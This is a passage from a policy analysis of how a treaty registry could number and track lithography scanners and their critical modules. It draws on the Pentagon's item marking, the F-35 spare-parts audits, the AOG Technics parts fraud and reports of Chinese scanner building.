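A registry of optics would also count some scanners early. The first projection optics for the 0.55 machine left Zeiss on 11 July 2023, and the first finished scanner left ASML on 21 December, according to Zeiss (2024). If a set of optics counted as a scanner from the day it left the factory, as a missile did under START, the registry would have listed a scanner more than five months too soon. The gap between the numbers of lenses and scanners was larger when Zeiss began making the Starlith 1900i. By July 2007, Zeiss had qualified more than ten of the lenses for installation, but only one finished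 scanner had reached a customer. A treaty could avoid this early counting by listing uninstalled sets separately.

Repairs to individual lenses and mirrors are a more serious problem. If the number is on the housing, engineers could replace all six mirrors of an EUV scanner over the years without changing the number. A workshop could then put the old mirrors into an unnumbered housing, although aligning them would be very hard, and the registry would have no entry for the result. Numbering each mirror would close this gap, but the registry would then cover several parts instead of one.

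Then there is the matter of reading the number. DUV lenses work in a controlled gas, and an inspector could perhaps see a mark on the housing after a technician removed a panel. EUV optics are inside the vacuum chamber, so she would have to wait for a repair. A copy of the number on the outside of the machine would be easy to read but would prove little about what was inside. (The small optical errors particular to each set might reveal an exchange without anyone opening the chamber.)

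An EUV scanner's drive laser would be easier to inspect than the mirrors, because it stands outside the vacuum chamber. It also has few suppliers. VerWey lists only TRUMPF and ASML's subsidiary Cymer for the lasers in EUV light sources. But engineers repair the drive laser often, probably part by part. A country with a strong laser industry would also have a better chance of replacing it than of replacing the mirrors.

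### The control computer and its software licence

Unlike any mechanical part, a control computer can send its number to the registry every minute without anyone entering the cleanroom. The scanner also needs its software. ASML describes its scanners as a hybrid of hardware and software, and says they could not print ever smaller features without the control programs.

Some of that software has to suit the individual machine. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* describes thousands of actuators that slightly adjust the positions of individual lenses and mirrors. Their settings presumably depend on the particular optics, so a copy of the software from another scanner would print badly until somebody recalibrated it.

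The manufacturer could use this dependence by issuing one digital licence per scanner, requiring the software to renew it every month, and investigating if two machines used the same licence. In the rebuild case, the owner would need a licence for the new model. ASML has not published whether its licences work this way.

The computer is a poor place for a permanent number because electronics become obsolete sooner than the rest of the scanner. In practice, the number would be stored in a file, which people can copy. In the reassembly case, the second scanner could run on a copy of number 7's software in a building with no outside connection, and the manufacturer would continue to receive messages only from the first scanner. Someone might also be able to remove a licence check, since Chinese engineers have reportedly written their own programs to unlock restricted settings.

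Owners comply with a licence in large part because they want to keep receiving updates and repairs. A country that has already lost ASML's support has less reason to comply, and it is also more likely than others to want an undeclared scanner.

### A position on the factory floor

The registry could number the places where scanners stand instead of the scanners. According to VerWey, an EUV machine arrives in 40 containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. It needs power, cooling, a very stable floor and room for its light source. It also has to work with a track, the machine that coats and develops the wafers, and engineers match the track to the scanner mechanically and thermally. A fab therefore has a limited number of places where a scanner can operate, and an inspector could count them by walking through the building.

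A number on the floor doesn't wear out, and people can read it without touching the machine. It also stays the same whichever parts engineers replace. Arms control treaties treated missile silos in a similar way, and the approach could work well as a limit on a declared fab. The merger would cause no trouble either, because one of the two positions would be empty.

Identifying a scanner by its position fails when machines move. Nikon sells used scanners in China and offers to relocate installed ones, and each move would end the scanner's recorded history and start a new one. A fab could also remove the scanner at position 7 and install a better one there without changing the registry entry. Above all, a workshop in an undeclared building has no numbered positions, because an inspector would have to find the building before numbering them.

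### A number that belongs to no part

Companies keep their registration numbers while their staff, offices and owners change. The registry could issue a similar number to a scanner as a legal entity, with written rules for what happens to the number.

For example, the rules might give the number to the machine that stays in service, so that no repair could accidentally destroy its identity. If engineers combined two scanners into one, the registry would close both entries and open a third. If they rebuilt a machine as a different model, the registry would give it a new number that referred to the old one. These rules would also settle Hobbes's case, because the machine on the fab floor would remain number 7 and the workshop's machine would be a new scanner that its owner had to declare.

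An inspector who wants to know whether a machine is number 7 can compare the file only with whatever label the owner has attached. Someone could swap the files of two similar scanners overnight. Because issuing a number doesn't require a factory, the numbers can't limit how many machines exist. This kind of identity depends on honest reporting unless something physical connects each file to a machine.

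### How each rule counts

The table applies each rule to the four cases. It assumes that the registry counts a numbered part until someone proves it was destroyed, and that the secret workshop reports nothing. A plus sign means the registry shows too many scanners, and a minus sign means it shows too few.

| Number attached to | Gradual replacement | Reassembly | Merger | Rebuild as a restricted model |
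|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type plate | Correct | −1 | +1 until the owner surrenders the spare plate | −1 restricted scanner |
| Metrology frame | Correct, but the number changes | Correct if the replacement frame has a number, otherwise −1 | +1 while the second frame exists | −1 restricted scanner |
| Projection optics | Correct, but the number changes | Correct if engineers replaced the whole set with a numbered one, otherwise −1 | +1 while the damaged set exists | Correct |
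| Control computer and licence | Correct | −1 if the workshop copies the software | Correct if the manufacturer cancels one licence, otherwise +1 | Correct if the manufacturer issues a new licence, otherwise −1 restricted scanner |
| Floor position | Correct | −1 | Correct | −1 restricted scanner |
| Documents only | Correct | −1 | Correct if the owner reports it, otherwise +1 | Correct if the owner reports it, otherwise −1 restricted scanner |

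Gradual replacement causes no miscount under any rule. Reassembly is the hardest case, and scanners can be counted correctly without the workshop's cooperation only if the frame or the optics carry the identity. The optics are the better choice because an unnumbered set is much harder to obtain than an unnumbered frame.

A treaty should prefer a rule that tends to overcount scanners, because owners have a reason to correct an overcount but not an undercount. If a damaged set of optics counts as a scanner, it uses up one of the scanners the treaty allows the owner, who then has every reason to call the inspectors and have the set destroyed. An owner whose registry entry shows one scanner too few can keep an extra scanner and will not report the error. Identifying scanners by a number on the optics mostly leads to overcounts, provided that engineers replace whole sets and nobody can make sets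 outside the registry.

### A stable name or a firm limit

A registry number has two jobs that favour different parts. As a name, it should be on something that engineers rarely replace. As a limit, it should be on something scarce that no scanner can do without. For the optics, the limit is a simple inequality:

working scanners ≤ registered sets of optics + sets from outside the registry

The last term is probably zero for EUV production scanners today. For immersion scanners, it already includes the lenses in the new Chinese machines, and it would also include Nikon's if Japan stayed out of the treaty. No such inequality holds for type plates. A plate identifies a scanner very well, but the number of plates doesn't limit the number of working scanners, because a scanner can work without one.

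The projection optics are a less satisfactory choice for carrying the scanner's identity. Suppose engineers swap the optics of scanners 3 and 4, two standard EUV machines in the same fab. If the serial number belongs to the optics, the scanners have also swapped identities, export licences and inspection records, even though the engineers moved only two tons of each 180-ton machine.

How much this matters depends on how often it happens. If engineers exchanged one set in 50 a year, which is a guess, about six of the 314 EUV scanners in operation would change numbers annually, and the registry could record which number replaced which. For today's standard EUV scanners, a number on the projection optics could therefore come close to serving as both a name and a limit, if inspectors had a way to read it. The 0.55 machine is less suitable because engineers can swap its mirrors individually. Each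 swap would make the number a worse name, and the old mirrors would make it a weaker limit.

No single part of an immersion scanner does both jobs. The lenses come from several countries, and a lens column may contain repolished glass from other machines. The metrology frame is harder to exchange, but it can be reused in a different model, and a country that couldn't make the lens might still be able to make the frame.

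## How would identifiers on individual modules work?

No single part of an immersion scanner can serve as both a stable name and a firm limit, so a registry could use separate numbers for these two purposes. The scanner would have a permanent number not tied to any of its parts. Each critical module would have its own number, and a configuration record would list which modules are in which scanner, with the date of each change.

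No published treaty proposal works out such a scheme, but parts of it exist elsewhere. European gun registers already combine a main number with the numbers of essential components. The US Defense Department requires a number on many parts embedded in larger items and another on the item that contains them, according to GAO's *Defense Logistics* (2012). (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.)

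### What the registry would record

Governments would first have to agree which types of module are critical. Suppose they choose five: the light source, the illuminator, the mask stage, the projection optics and the wafer stage, counting a pair of wafer stages as one module. The metrology frame might not qualify, because it is easier to copy than the optics.

The maker of each module would then give it a number before it leaves the factory, and nobody would ever reuse that number. The registry would issue the scanner's number separately. It would hold three kinds of entry:

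| Entry | Fields |
|---|---|
| Scanner | Permanent number, model, wavelength, numerical aperture, wafers per hour, owner, site, status |
| Module | Number, type, maker, design, scanner models it fits, owner, location, status, latest identity check |
| Configuration record | Scanner number, position in the scanner, module number, dates of installation and removal, name of the engineer |

The speed would need updating after every upgrade that raises it, and the list of models a module fits would need updating whenever ASML makes old hardware compatible with a new product line.

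A module can have only one location at a time, which may be a scanner, a store, a workshop or a truck. If it is in a scanner, it counts only there, like the engine of a helicopter. If it is not, it belongs to the spare pool, which means all uninstalled modules held for maintenance, including those under repair. For each type of module, a country's figures then have to balance:

modules at the start of the year + arrivals − departures − destroyed modules = installed modules + spare pool at the end of the year

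Arrivals include new modules from the country's own factories. Nuclear inspectors check a similar balance for uranium, though they have to allow for measurement error. Wafer stages are counted in whole numbers, so a difference of one is a real discrepancy.

Seven kinds of event would change the entries:

| Event | Who reports it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | The module's maker | The module's entry opens |
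| Transfer | Sender and receiver, separately | The module is "in transit" until the receiver confirms its arrival |
| Installation | The fab and the service engineer | The module leaves the spare pool and joins a configuration record |
| Removal | The fab and the service engineer | The module joins the spare pool, and the scanner is incomplete until it gets another |
| Repair | The workshop | The number stays the same, and the entry lists replaced parts and new measurements |
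| Harvest | Whoever dismantles the scanner | Each reusable module joins the spare pool |
| Destruction | The owner, with an inspector present | The module's entry closes |

Repairs need the most careful rule, because a workshop might build one good wafer stage out of two broken ones, which is Hobbes's problem on a smaller scale. The number could stay with one named part, such as the stage's base, and the registry could keep the other stage's entry open until an inspector has seen its remains destroyed. If engineers can swap the smaller pieces one by one, as they can with the mirrors of the 0.55 EUV machine, each piece probably needs its own number.

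The 90 days that Scher and colleagues allow for updates to chip registers would be too long for scanner modules, because someone could take a stage out of storage, use it for two months and return it before the next report. A limit of a few days would be more useful, and a service engineer already has to write up the job.

### When does a scanner's entry open and close?

An EUV machine arrives in crates and is assembled on site. If its entry opened when it printed its first wafer, an owner could keep a nearly finished machine unregistered by never declaring it finished. If the machine counted from the day its crates left the factory, it would use up part of the fab's treaty limit before it could print.

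Numbered modules make this easier to solve, because each module already has an entry while it is in its crate. The scanner's entry could open with the status "under assembly" when the manufacturer assigns a set of modules to an order. The machine would start to count against the limit when engineers install the last critical module, or a fixed time after the first crate reaches the site, whichever comes first. Without that deadline, an owner could leave the mask stage in the next room indefinitely and claim to have no scanner. START had a similar fallback for missile silos.

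From then on the scanner would stay registered during repairs, even if its optics were back in Germany for six months. Its entry would close only when every critical module had either moved to another entry or been destroyed in front of an inspector. If a wafer stage were missing from one of ASML's 26 decommissioned EUV machines, that machine's entry would stay open and count against someone's limit until the stage was found. A machine later built from the harvested modules would get a new number.

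The registry would also have to cover the hundreds of EUV machines already running, and no fab would stop one just to have a mirror engraved. The Defense Department faced the same problem and allowed "virtual" numbers. GAO gives the example of a part embedded in another item, which officials can register without removing it for marking. A scanner registry could take its first virtual numbers from ASML's service records, and engineers could mark each module the next time it comes out for repair. Until then, no inspector would have seen the module that the number refers to.

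### A missing wafer stage

Suppose a fab has two scanners, A and B, with one wafer stage each, and one spare stage. The stages are W1, W2 and W3.

| Event | Scanner A | Scanner B | Store | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | W1 | W2 | W3 | Empty |
| W1 fails, and engineers replace it with W3 | W3 | W2 | Empty | W1 |
| The workshop repairs W1, and engineers put it into B in place of W2 | W3 | W1 | W2 | Empty |
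| An inspector visits | W3 | W1 | Empty | Empty |

A registry of whole machines would show no change, because there were two scanners at the start and there are still two, both in working order. But the module record lists three stages, and the inspector can find only two. From the record, she also knows which stage is missing, when it came out of scanner B, and which engineer signed for it.

This doesn't prove that anyone is building an undeclared scanner. W2 may be on its way to a repair centre, with the paperwork a week behind, or somebody may have scrapped it without telling the registry. The treaty would need to set a deadline for the owner to find it and specify what happens if the owner misses that deadline. One option is to count the missing stage as if it were in a working scanner.

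The owner could also lie by not reporting the second swap. The record would still have W2 in scanner B and W1 in the workshop, so an inspector who read the number on B's stage would find the wrong one. The owner might move W2's label to the stage in B to match the record, but then there would be no W1 in the workshop. However he moves the labels, one number will have no stage, because there are three numbers and only two stages. He would need a third object that an inspector would accept as a wafer stage, such as a convincing dummy or a stage from outside the registry.

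If the inspector checks one building a day, he has an easier option. He can show her the same stage in the store on Monday and, with a different label, in the workshop on Tuesday. She could prevent this by sealing each stage as she counts it, or by having colleagues check every site at the same time.

### How can a number be tied to an object?

The simplest method is to mark the module. The US Department of Defense, for example, puts a square two-dimensional bar code on an item, and the user scans it with a bar code reader and sends the number to a database. The code can be on a label or a metal plate, or marked directly on the part, for example by engraving. Engraving is better for a lithography scanner module, since an owner can unscrew a plate, and a paper label inside an EUV vacuum chamber would give off gases that could dirty the mirrors. But a competent machine shop could engrave the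 same number on a second object, so a mark alone protects mainly against mistakes.

A seal shows whether someone has opened a container or separated two parts. Seals would suit spare modules, which may stay in a crate for months. An inspector could record the numbers on the crate and the module inside, much as START paired the numbers of a missile and its canister. After that, the inspector would only need to check the seal. Seals are less useful on a working scanner because engineers would break them at almost every repair.

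Modules with electronics could carry a signed electronic identity. The maker builds in a small chip that holds a secret key. An inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns a signature that only that key could have produced. The random number is different each time, so replaying an old answer would not work. The chip is much harder to copy than an engraved number, but the signature proves only that the chip is present. A technician who can move the chip from one stage to another can move the identity with it, unless the maker has placed the chip where removal would destroy it. On a mirror, the chip would have to go on the mount, where it would be easier to separate from the mirror itself.

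### Do scanners have fingerprints?

Ideally, a module's identity would be a property of the module itself. *Enhancing Co-packaging Optics Enabled Silicon Photonics Security Assurance Hardware Fingerprinting* (2026) describes this for photonic chips, which carry signals as light. Even a good factory makes chips with slight, nanometre-scale differences. The designers add a pattern of tiny structures whose response to light depends on these differences. A buyer can measure that response at any point in the supply chain and compare it with the original measurement.

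Aberrations, the small errors particular to each set of projection optics, might serve the same purpose. Engineers commonly describe them with 37 numbers called Zernike coefficients, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Using scanner systematic signatures to enhance OPC modeling*. Each coefficient gives the strength of one standard shape of error. In EUV machines, the differences are large enough to matter in production. Semiconductor Digest reports that mirror aberrations can shift parts of the printed pattern by up to 3 nanometres, and that a mask designed to cancel one machine's errors would be good only for that machine.

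Fabs try to remove these errors, however, unlike the structures on a photonic chip. A fab wants all its scanners to print a pattern the same way, so that a wafer can go to whichever machine is free. *Tool mismatch reduction using aberration map of the tools* (2025), a patent, describes measuring the aberrations of two or more scanners and adjusting their Zernike coefficients to reduce the differences in what they print. Another patent document, *Wavefront optimization for tuning scanner based on performance matching*, starts from a scanner's "lens fingerprint" and calculates how to adjust the lens so that the scanner performs more like a reference scanner. An inspector who compared only the raw coefficients might conclude that someone had replaced the optics when an engineer had only tuned them.

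Some of the pattern should survive tuning, because the adjusters can produce only certain shapes of error. If they could freely change 12 of the 37 coefficients, which is an invented figure, the other 25 would still be available for comparison. More generally, an inspector could calculate

remaining pattern = measured aberrations − the closest pattern the adjusters can produce

and compare this remainder from one visit to the next. She would need the manufacturer's model of the lens to do it. The remainder may also be very small. The total wavefront error of a modern DUV lens is about two nanometres or less, and heat from the exposure light changes the aberrations during use, so the difference between two lenses could be lost in the noise.

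Repair changes an optical fingerprint more than tuning does. After a lens replacement like the one Rogalsky and colleagues patented, the aberrations of the whole column depend partly on glass from another machine. There seems to be no published test of whether anyone could still recognise a set of optics after such a repair, or even after a few years of normal adjustment. A treaty should not rely on aberrations as proof of identity until somebody has run that test on a few dozen scanners.

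Overlay errors look even less suitable for recognising wafer stages. The pattern of misplaced features on a wafer depends on the stage, the optics and the calibration, and engineers recalibrate after a swap. A stage moved from scanner A to scanner B would probably leave a different pattern in each.

Both kinds of measurement could still work as alarms. If a scanner's remaining aberration pattern changes sharply between two visits and nobody has reported a repair, the inspector has good reason to ask for the housing to be opened. After a declared repair, the workshop could measure the optics again and add the result to the module's entry, so the next comparison starts from the new pattern. This works only if the inspector trusts that the module was the right one on the day of the repair, and the best evidence for that is a mark or chip she reads while the machine is open.

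### The Pentagon's numbered items

The Defense Department has tried to number its property on a far larger scale. It began requiring marks on certain new items in 2003 and on existing stock in 2004. The requirement generally covered items that cost at least $5,000, as well as cheaper items that were essential or needed tight control.

Eight years later, officials disagreed on how many items they had to mark. The armed services and the Defense Logistics Agency, which stores supplies for them, told GAO that 122 million existing items met the criteria, while an internal task force had estimated about 60 million. Officials also had no reliable count of the items already marked. The services reported 2.7 million, but the department's registry contained 4.9 million. Virtual numbers may explain some of that gap, because an item with a virtual number enters the registry before anyone has marked it.

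The Army and Air Force had each marked about 1.2 million items of old stock. The Navy, with half the total, had no general plan, and the Defense Logistics Agency had no marking equipment and did not intend to start marking. Suppliers did better with new goods and had registered more than 11 million items by January 2012. But some of their bar codes had missing or badly formatted data, and Army and Marine Corps staff spent an average of 10 to 15 minutes checking each faulty one. By early 2017 the registry held about 32.7 million items, according to A2B Tracking, a company that sells tracking systems.

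The department's experience suggests marking new modules at the factory from the first day, without waiting for the old ones to be marked. It also gives little reason to expect the registry to pay for itself. The task force had predicted savings of $3 billion to $5 billion a year, nearly all from better maintenance, based on five case studies. GAO pointed out that all five programmes had tracked individual items without the department's new marks. ASML presumably gets these benefits already from its own serial numbers, so a treaty's numbers would mostly be an extra cost.

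### F-35 parts in the repair loop

The closest parallel to a pool of scanner modules is probably the stock of spare parts for the F-35, an American fighter jet. The countries that fly it share one pool of parts, which the Defense Department owns, and contractors manage much of it. GAO's *F-35 Program*, published in November 2026, puts the pool at about 26 million parts worth $31 billion, in more than 700 places around the world. It finds that the department's records of these parts are outdated, inaccurate and incomplete.

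About 17,000 parts in maintenance or repair, worth around $1.3 billion, were missing from the department's property system in March 2026. They averaged some $76,000 each, compared with about $1,200 for the pool as a whole. So the missing records were for expensive, repairable components that were outside any aircraft, which corresponds to the stage at which W2 disappeared from the scanner registry.

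A missing record does not mean a missing part, as GAO's director for the audit, Asif Khan, told the Anadolu news agency, according to UA.News' *US auditors find gaps in accounting for $31B in F-35 parts*. According to Cook's *Pentagon under scrutiny over F-35 jet parts worth $1.3B* (2026), the main contractors usually had separate records of the 17,000, although GAO warned that these might also be wrong or incomplete. But the department had not checked them, and for an inspector, a part known only from the owner's files is not much better than a lost one.

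Much of the trouble came from copying data between systems. The department's software can record changes as they happen, but it is not connected to the software of the two main contractors, Lockheed Martin and Pratt & Whitney. UA.News' *Pentagon cannot track over 17,000 F-35 parts* notes that they send data on the shared pool every quarter, so some entries are more than three months old. The programme office has no procedure for checking the data before entering it, and some parts had a listed price of one cent or less. The Vanguard USA's *GAO* adds that only 29% of the part records in one submission had a serial number. The pool includes bolts and screws, which makes the low share less serious, but it would still be hard to follow one particular object through these files.

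Physical counts haven't solved the problem either. The office has spent at least $17 million on them since the 2020 fiscal year, and its 2025 counts still missed some parts. In some cases neither the department nor the main contractors knew where subcontractors' stores were, so nobody could visit them. A full inventory is due in March 2027.

An earlier audit, GAO's *F-35 Program* (2023), traced part of the problem to a disagreement between officials and contractors over whether the spares were "government-furnished property". If they were not, the contractors did not have to enter them in the system that tracks losses. One contractor had lost more than a million parts worth over $85 million since 2018, and the programme office had reviewed less than 2% of those losses. In March 2023 the department sent the contractor a contract change that listed the spares as government property, and the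 contractor rejected it 13 days later. By March 2026 the office still did not know what had happened to the lost parts.

The million lost parts were worth $85 million, or about $85 each, so most were probably small. But the losses also included 34 actuator doors worth $3.2 million together.

A scanner registry would be tiny by comparison, and most of its modules would come from a few manufacturers with good reasons to keep track of them. But it would be harder to keep accurate in one respect. The Defense Department and, in principle, its contractors want to know where its parts are, while a government that wanted an undeclared scanner would benefit from a dispute over whether spares count, a three-month delay, or an unlisted store.

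### Forged papers

Relying on a document instead of a check can let forgeries through, as happened with AOG Technics, a small British company that traded aircraft engine parts. An aircraft part normally comes with an authorised release certificate confirming that it is fit to fly. Between January 2019 and July 2023, AOG sold more than 60,000 parts worth £6.9 million with forged certificates, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*. Its director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, altered genuine certificates on his home computer and invented employees to sign emails and documents.

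A technician at TAP, the Portuguese airline, doubted that a supposedly new part was new, so TAP contacted Safran, the French company named on the certificate. Safran confirmed that the document was fake, which ended a fraud that had lasted four and a half years (Broderick, 2026, *AOG Technics Fraudster Gets Prison Sentence*). Airlines then had to ground aircraft with AOG parts. The Serious Fraud Office put the losses to airlines and manufacturers at £39.3 million, nearly six times what the parts had sold for. A court sentenced Zamora to four years and eight months in prison in February 2026.

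Aviation Week's *How To Eliminate Unapproved Parts In Aviation* argues that the system largely worked but had a gap. That gives the technician fair credit, but 60,000 parts had been sold by the time he or she spoke up. A buyer of a scanner module should check its certificate against the maker's own records rather than accept it as proof. Aviation is moving in this direction. In an industry survey that GE Aerospace published, 70% of respondents had taken steps towards digital certificates or other digital ways of checking documents.

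A digital signature would have stopped Zamora from altering certificates at home, but it would not have shown whether the part in the box was the one described on the certificate. Somebody raised the alarm after looking at the part.

### How much work would it be?

ASML reports 314 EUV machines in operation. At five modules per machine, that makes 1,570 installed modules, not counting spares. If each machine's two wafer stages need separate numbers, the total is 1,884. There may be around 1,500 immersion scanners, though this is a guess, and including them would bring the registry to roughly 9,000 installed modules. The F-35 pool has almost 3,000 times as many parts.

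The number of reports also looks manageable. If engineers swap each of the 1,570 EUV modules once every four years, they carry out about 390 swaps a year. A typical swap produces five reports: the removal, the installation, the transfer to a workshop, the repair and the transfer back. That makes just under 2,000 reports a year, or about five a day worldwide. To keep the number this low, the system would have to leave out consumables. Tin droplet generators alone, if each lasted 1,000 hours, would add more than 2,500 reports a year, and those reports would be of little use to inspectors.

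Inspections would cost more than paperwork, but checking only a random sample of modules to save money would often miss small losses. If inspectors look for a tenth of all registered modules, they have only a 10% chance of noticing that W2 is gone. If someone has taken a complete set of five, the chance that at least one is in the sample is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Checking half of the modules would raise that chance to 97%. Because there are so few modules, inspectors could aim to check all the spares every year and read the numbers inside each scanner whenever engineers open it for maintenance.

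Checks would have to run in both directions. Looking on the floor for each module in the registry shows whether it exists, and picking a crate in the store and looking up its number shows whether anyone has left a module off the list. GAO found that the F-35 inventories did neither check adequately.

### What would companies have to reveal?

A complete configuration record contains information that companies normally keep to themselves. A competitor could use the installation and removal dates to work out how long ASML's light sources last. A chipmaker's rivals could estimate its output from its list of scanners and their speeds, and see months in advance that it was planning an upgrade.

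Governments may worry about this more than companies do. A record of spare modules shows which fab has no replacement light source, and so where a refused export licence would do the most damage. China would have little reason to give such a record to an organisation that shared it with Washington while Congress was considering the MATCH Act.

Cryptography could help with part of this. A company could keep its full records and give the registry only a short code computed from each entry. Changing an entry later would produce a different code, so the company could not alter its records unnoticed. During an inspection, the company would reveal the entries for that site, and the inspector's computer would check them against the codes. Each entry would need to contain a long random number, because otherwise someone could discover its contents by trying every plausible module and location. The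 registry could still count entries, but it would have to ask the company where the modules were.

The drawback is that the registry's staff cannot compare hidden entries. If two fabs both claimed to have W2, staff with open records would notice at once, while staff with sealed records might not find out until inspectors had visited both fabs. A reasonable compromise would be to let the staff see module numbers, locations and dates, but seal the measurements, repair details and reasons for failure. The staff would still see much of the information that companies and governments worry about disclosing, so the scheme would depend on both trusting them to keep it confidential.

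## Can spare modules be made into a working scanner without the manufacturer?

Tracking modules is worthwhile only if someone other than ASML can build a working scanner from spares. If so, a missing wafer stage may end up in an undeclared scanner. Otherwise, it is mostly a bookkeeping problem, and a registry of whole machines would be enough.

No well-documented public case exists of outsiders building a complete scanner from another company's spare modules. The evidence is press reports about China, mostly based on anonymous sources, and the jobs they describe vary greatly in difficulty. Repairing or upgrading a scanner means replacing a few modules in a machine that already works. Rebuilding a known model means assembling a full set of its modules, for example making another NXT:1980i from NXT:1980i modules. A mixed machine combines modules that nobody designed to work together, such as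 a German lens, a Japanese sensor and a Chinese laser.

### Upgraded scanners in Chinese fabs

The best evidence is for upgrades to existing scanners. In December 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the upgrades, reported that Chinese fabs had improved their older ASML immersion scanners with parts from the secondary market. According to *China upgrades ASML kit to get around US controls* (2025), Fudzilla's summary of the article, the fabs bought better wafer stages, lenses and sensors abroad and shipped them to China, where outside engineers installed them. The work helped the fabs make more AI chips, though there is no figure for how many. It is unclear whether SMIC and Huawei, which both use these scanners for 7-nanometre-generation chips, obtained the full set of parts.

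ASML could not legally have done this work. The rules let it maintain scanners in China, but not improve their overlay or raise their speed by more than 1%. ASML told the Financial Times that it does not support upgrades the law forbids. If the report is right, someone else installed and calibrated the new stages well enough to improve on ASML's original machine. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* adds that some of the parts came from dismantled scanners outside China, and that the engineers included former lithography specialists.

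A short calculation shows why a fab would start with the wafer stage. If the errors from different modules are independent, they combine as

total overlay error = √(stage² + lens² + sensors²)

Suppose, with invented figures, that an old stage contributes 3 nanometres of overlay error and the lens and sensors contribute 1 nanometre each. The total, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squares, is 3.3 nanometres. A second-hand stage that contributes 1.5 nanometres would reduce the total to 2.1, which is below the American export threshold of 2.4 nanometres. A perfect lens with the old stage would only reduce it to 3.2, because the worst module always has the most influence on the total.

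These upgrades involved far less than building a scanner, because each machine was complete and working beforehand and kept its frame, software and most of its modules. The report does not show that anybody replaced a whole set of projection optics, since "lenses" could mean a few elements or small optics in the sensors.

### The Shenzhen prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that former ASML engineers had completed a prototype EUV machine in a secret Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. Its main sources, two people with knowledge of the project, said that the team took components from older ASML machines and bought others from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets, sometimes using intermediary companies to hide the buyer. One of them and a third source said that the prototype also contained export-restricted components from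 Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports.

The prototype was crude and filled nearly a whole factory floor, whereas an ASML machine is about the size of a school bus. It produced EUV light but had not made any working chips. The optics were the main weakness, because the team had struggled to get anything comparable to Zeiss's mirrors. A Chinese optics institute in Changchun had found a way to bring the light into the prototype's optical system, but that system still needed a lot of refinement. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

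Reuters did not say how much of the prototype was salvaged, or whether the older ASML machines were EUV or DUV models. But it described about 100 recent graduates reverse-engineering components from both kinds of scanner, which suggests that some EUV parts had reached China. *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, by Shah, Dey and Peverieri, reports ASML's denial in the 2026 dispute. Even if that denial is accurate, a supplier or a later owner could have sold the parts.

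The graduates take components apart and put them back together while a camera films each desk. They get a bonus when they succeed, presumably because the work is difficult.

Tom's Hardware's *China's reverse-engineered Frankenstein EUV chipmaking tool hasn't produced a single chip* repeats an unconfirmed rumour that the team got its parts after somebody intercepted an ASML light source in transit, copied down the part numbers, and ordered the same parts from various sellers. The rumour is still a useful warning against listing part numbers in a public registry, which would give buyers the same information.

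Later news has changed little. Richard Yu, a Huawei executive, told journalists that China was developing its own EUV equipment but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). The Chinese start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype light source at a Shanghai trade fair, without switching it on. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* compares the start-up's claimed output of just over 15 watts with the 250-watt sources that ASML introduced in 2018 and 2019. The real gap is probably larger, because Langdao Silex seems to have measured the light at the plasma, while ASML measures what is left after the collector.

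Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV scanner within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China's announcements of EUV progress are partly meant to persuade Washington that its export controls are pointless. He says China earlier claimed to have developed a 193-nanometre scanner, but he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

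### Immersion scanners made in China

China has made more progress with immersion scanners. In July 2026 The Information, a technology news site, first reported that an unnamed company planned to build about five that year and 20 the next. The next day, Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identified the company as Aishengna, citing one person familiar with the matter. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines and that fabs were testing them.

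Chinese fabs may accept a machine they would once have rejected. Sterling notes in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* that a weaker scanner normally means lower productivity and a higher cost per chip, but that a Chinese fab may prefer it to a foreign one that Washington could later cut off from servicing. Chinese fabs still depend on ASML for production. SMIC has bought domestic scanners for testing but makes most of its chips on ASML machines, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸製自製DUV首度進自家產線測試 華為扮演統籌者角色*.

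It is unclear how many companies are making these scanners. Potkin's source said that Aishengna had absorbed teams from a start-up called Yuliangsheng, and company records show the two at the same address. But in September 2026 the Financial Times described Yuliangsheng as a separate company that expected to produce 12 DUV machines by the end of the year. The five and the 12 may overlap, and the 12 may include dry scanners. A treaty that began now would have to settle this before it could start registering scanners.

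Yuliangsheng's machine is the closest known example of a mixed scanner. According to TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*, two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the machine uses Zeiss projection lenses. Zeiss replied that it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Both statements could be true, because industry insiders said buyers could get such lenses on the secondary market in China. SMIC and Huawei are testing the machine, and SMIC combines it with multiple exposures to reach the 7-nanometre generation.

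If the account is right, somebody has built a new scanner around a projection lens, which is the hardest module to make and which its manufacturer does not sell to them. A registry of whole machines would at most have shown that an old ASML scanner had gone out of service. A registry of projection optics would have included the lens only if it kept tracking lenses after their scanners were retired.

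The information about the lenses comes from only two people, and the report does not give the lenses' model or how many exist. The lenses could be whole lens columns, or loose elements that Yuliangsheng fits into its own column. The machines are also not very good yet. Analysts at UBS put Chinese lithography roughly where ASML was in 2004, and Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, expects the machines to take several years to approach ASML's productivity.

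### Filling the gaps in a salvaged set

Chinese scanner production matters for spare modules because a country that makes its own scanners needs to salvage only the modules it cannot make well enough itself. For example, a workshop with a second-hand Zeiss lens but no wafer stage cannot print. If a nearby factory makes wafer stages for domestic scanners, the workshop can order one.

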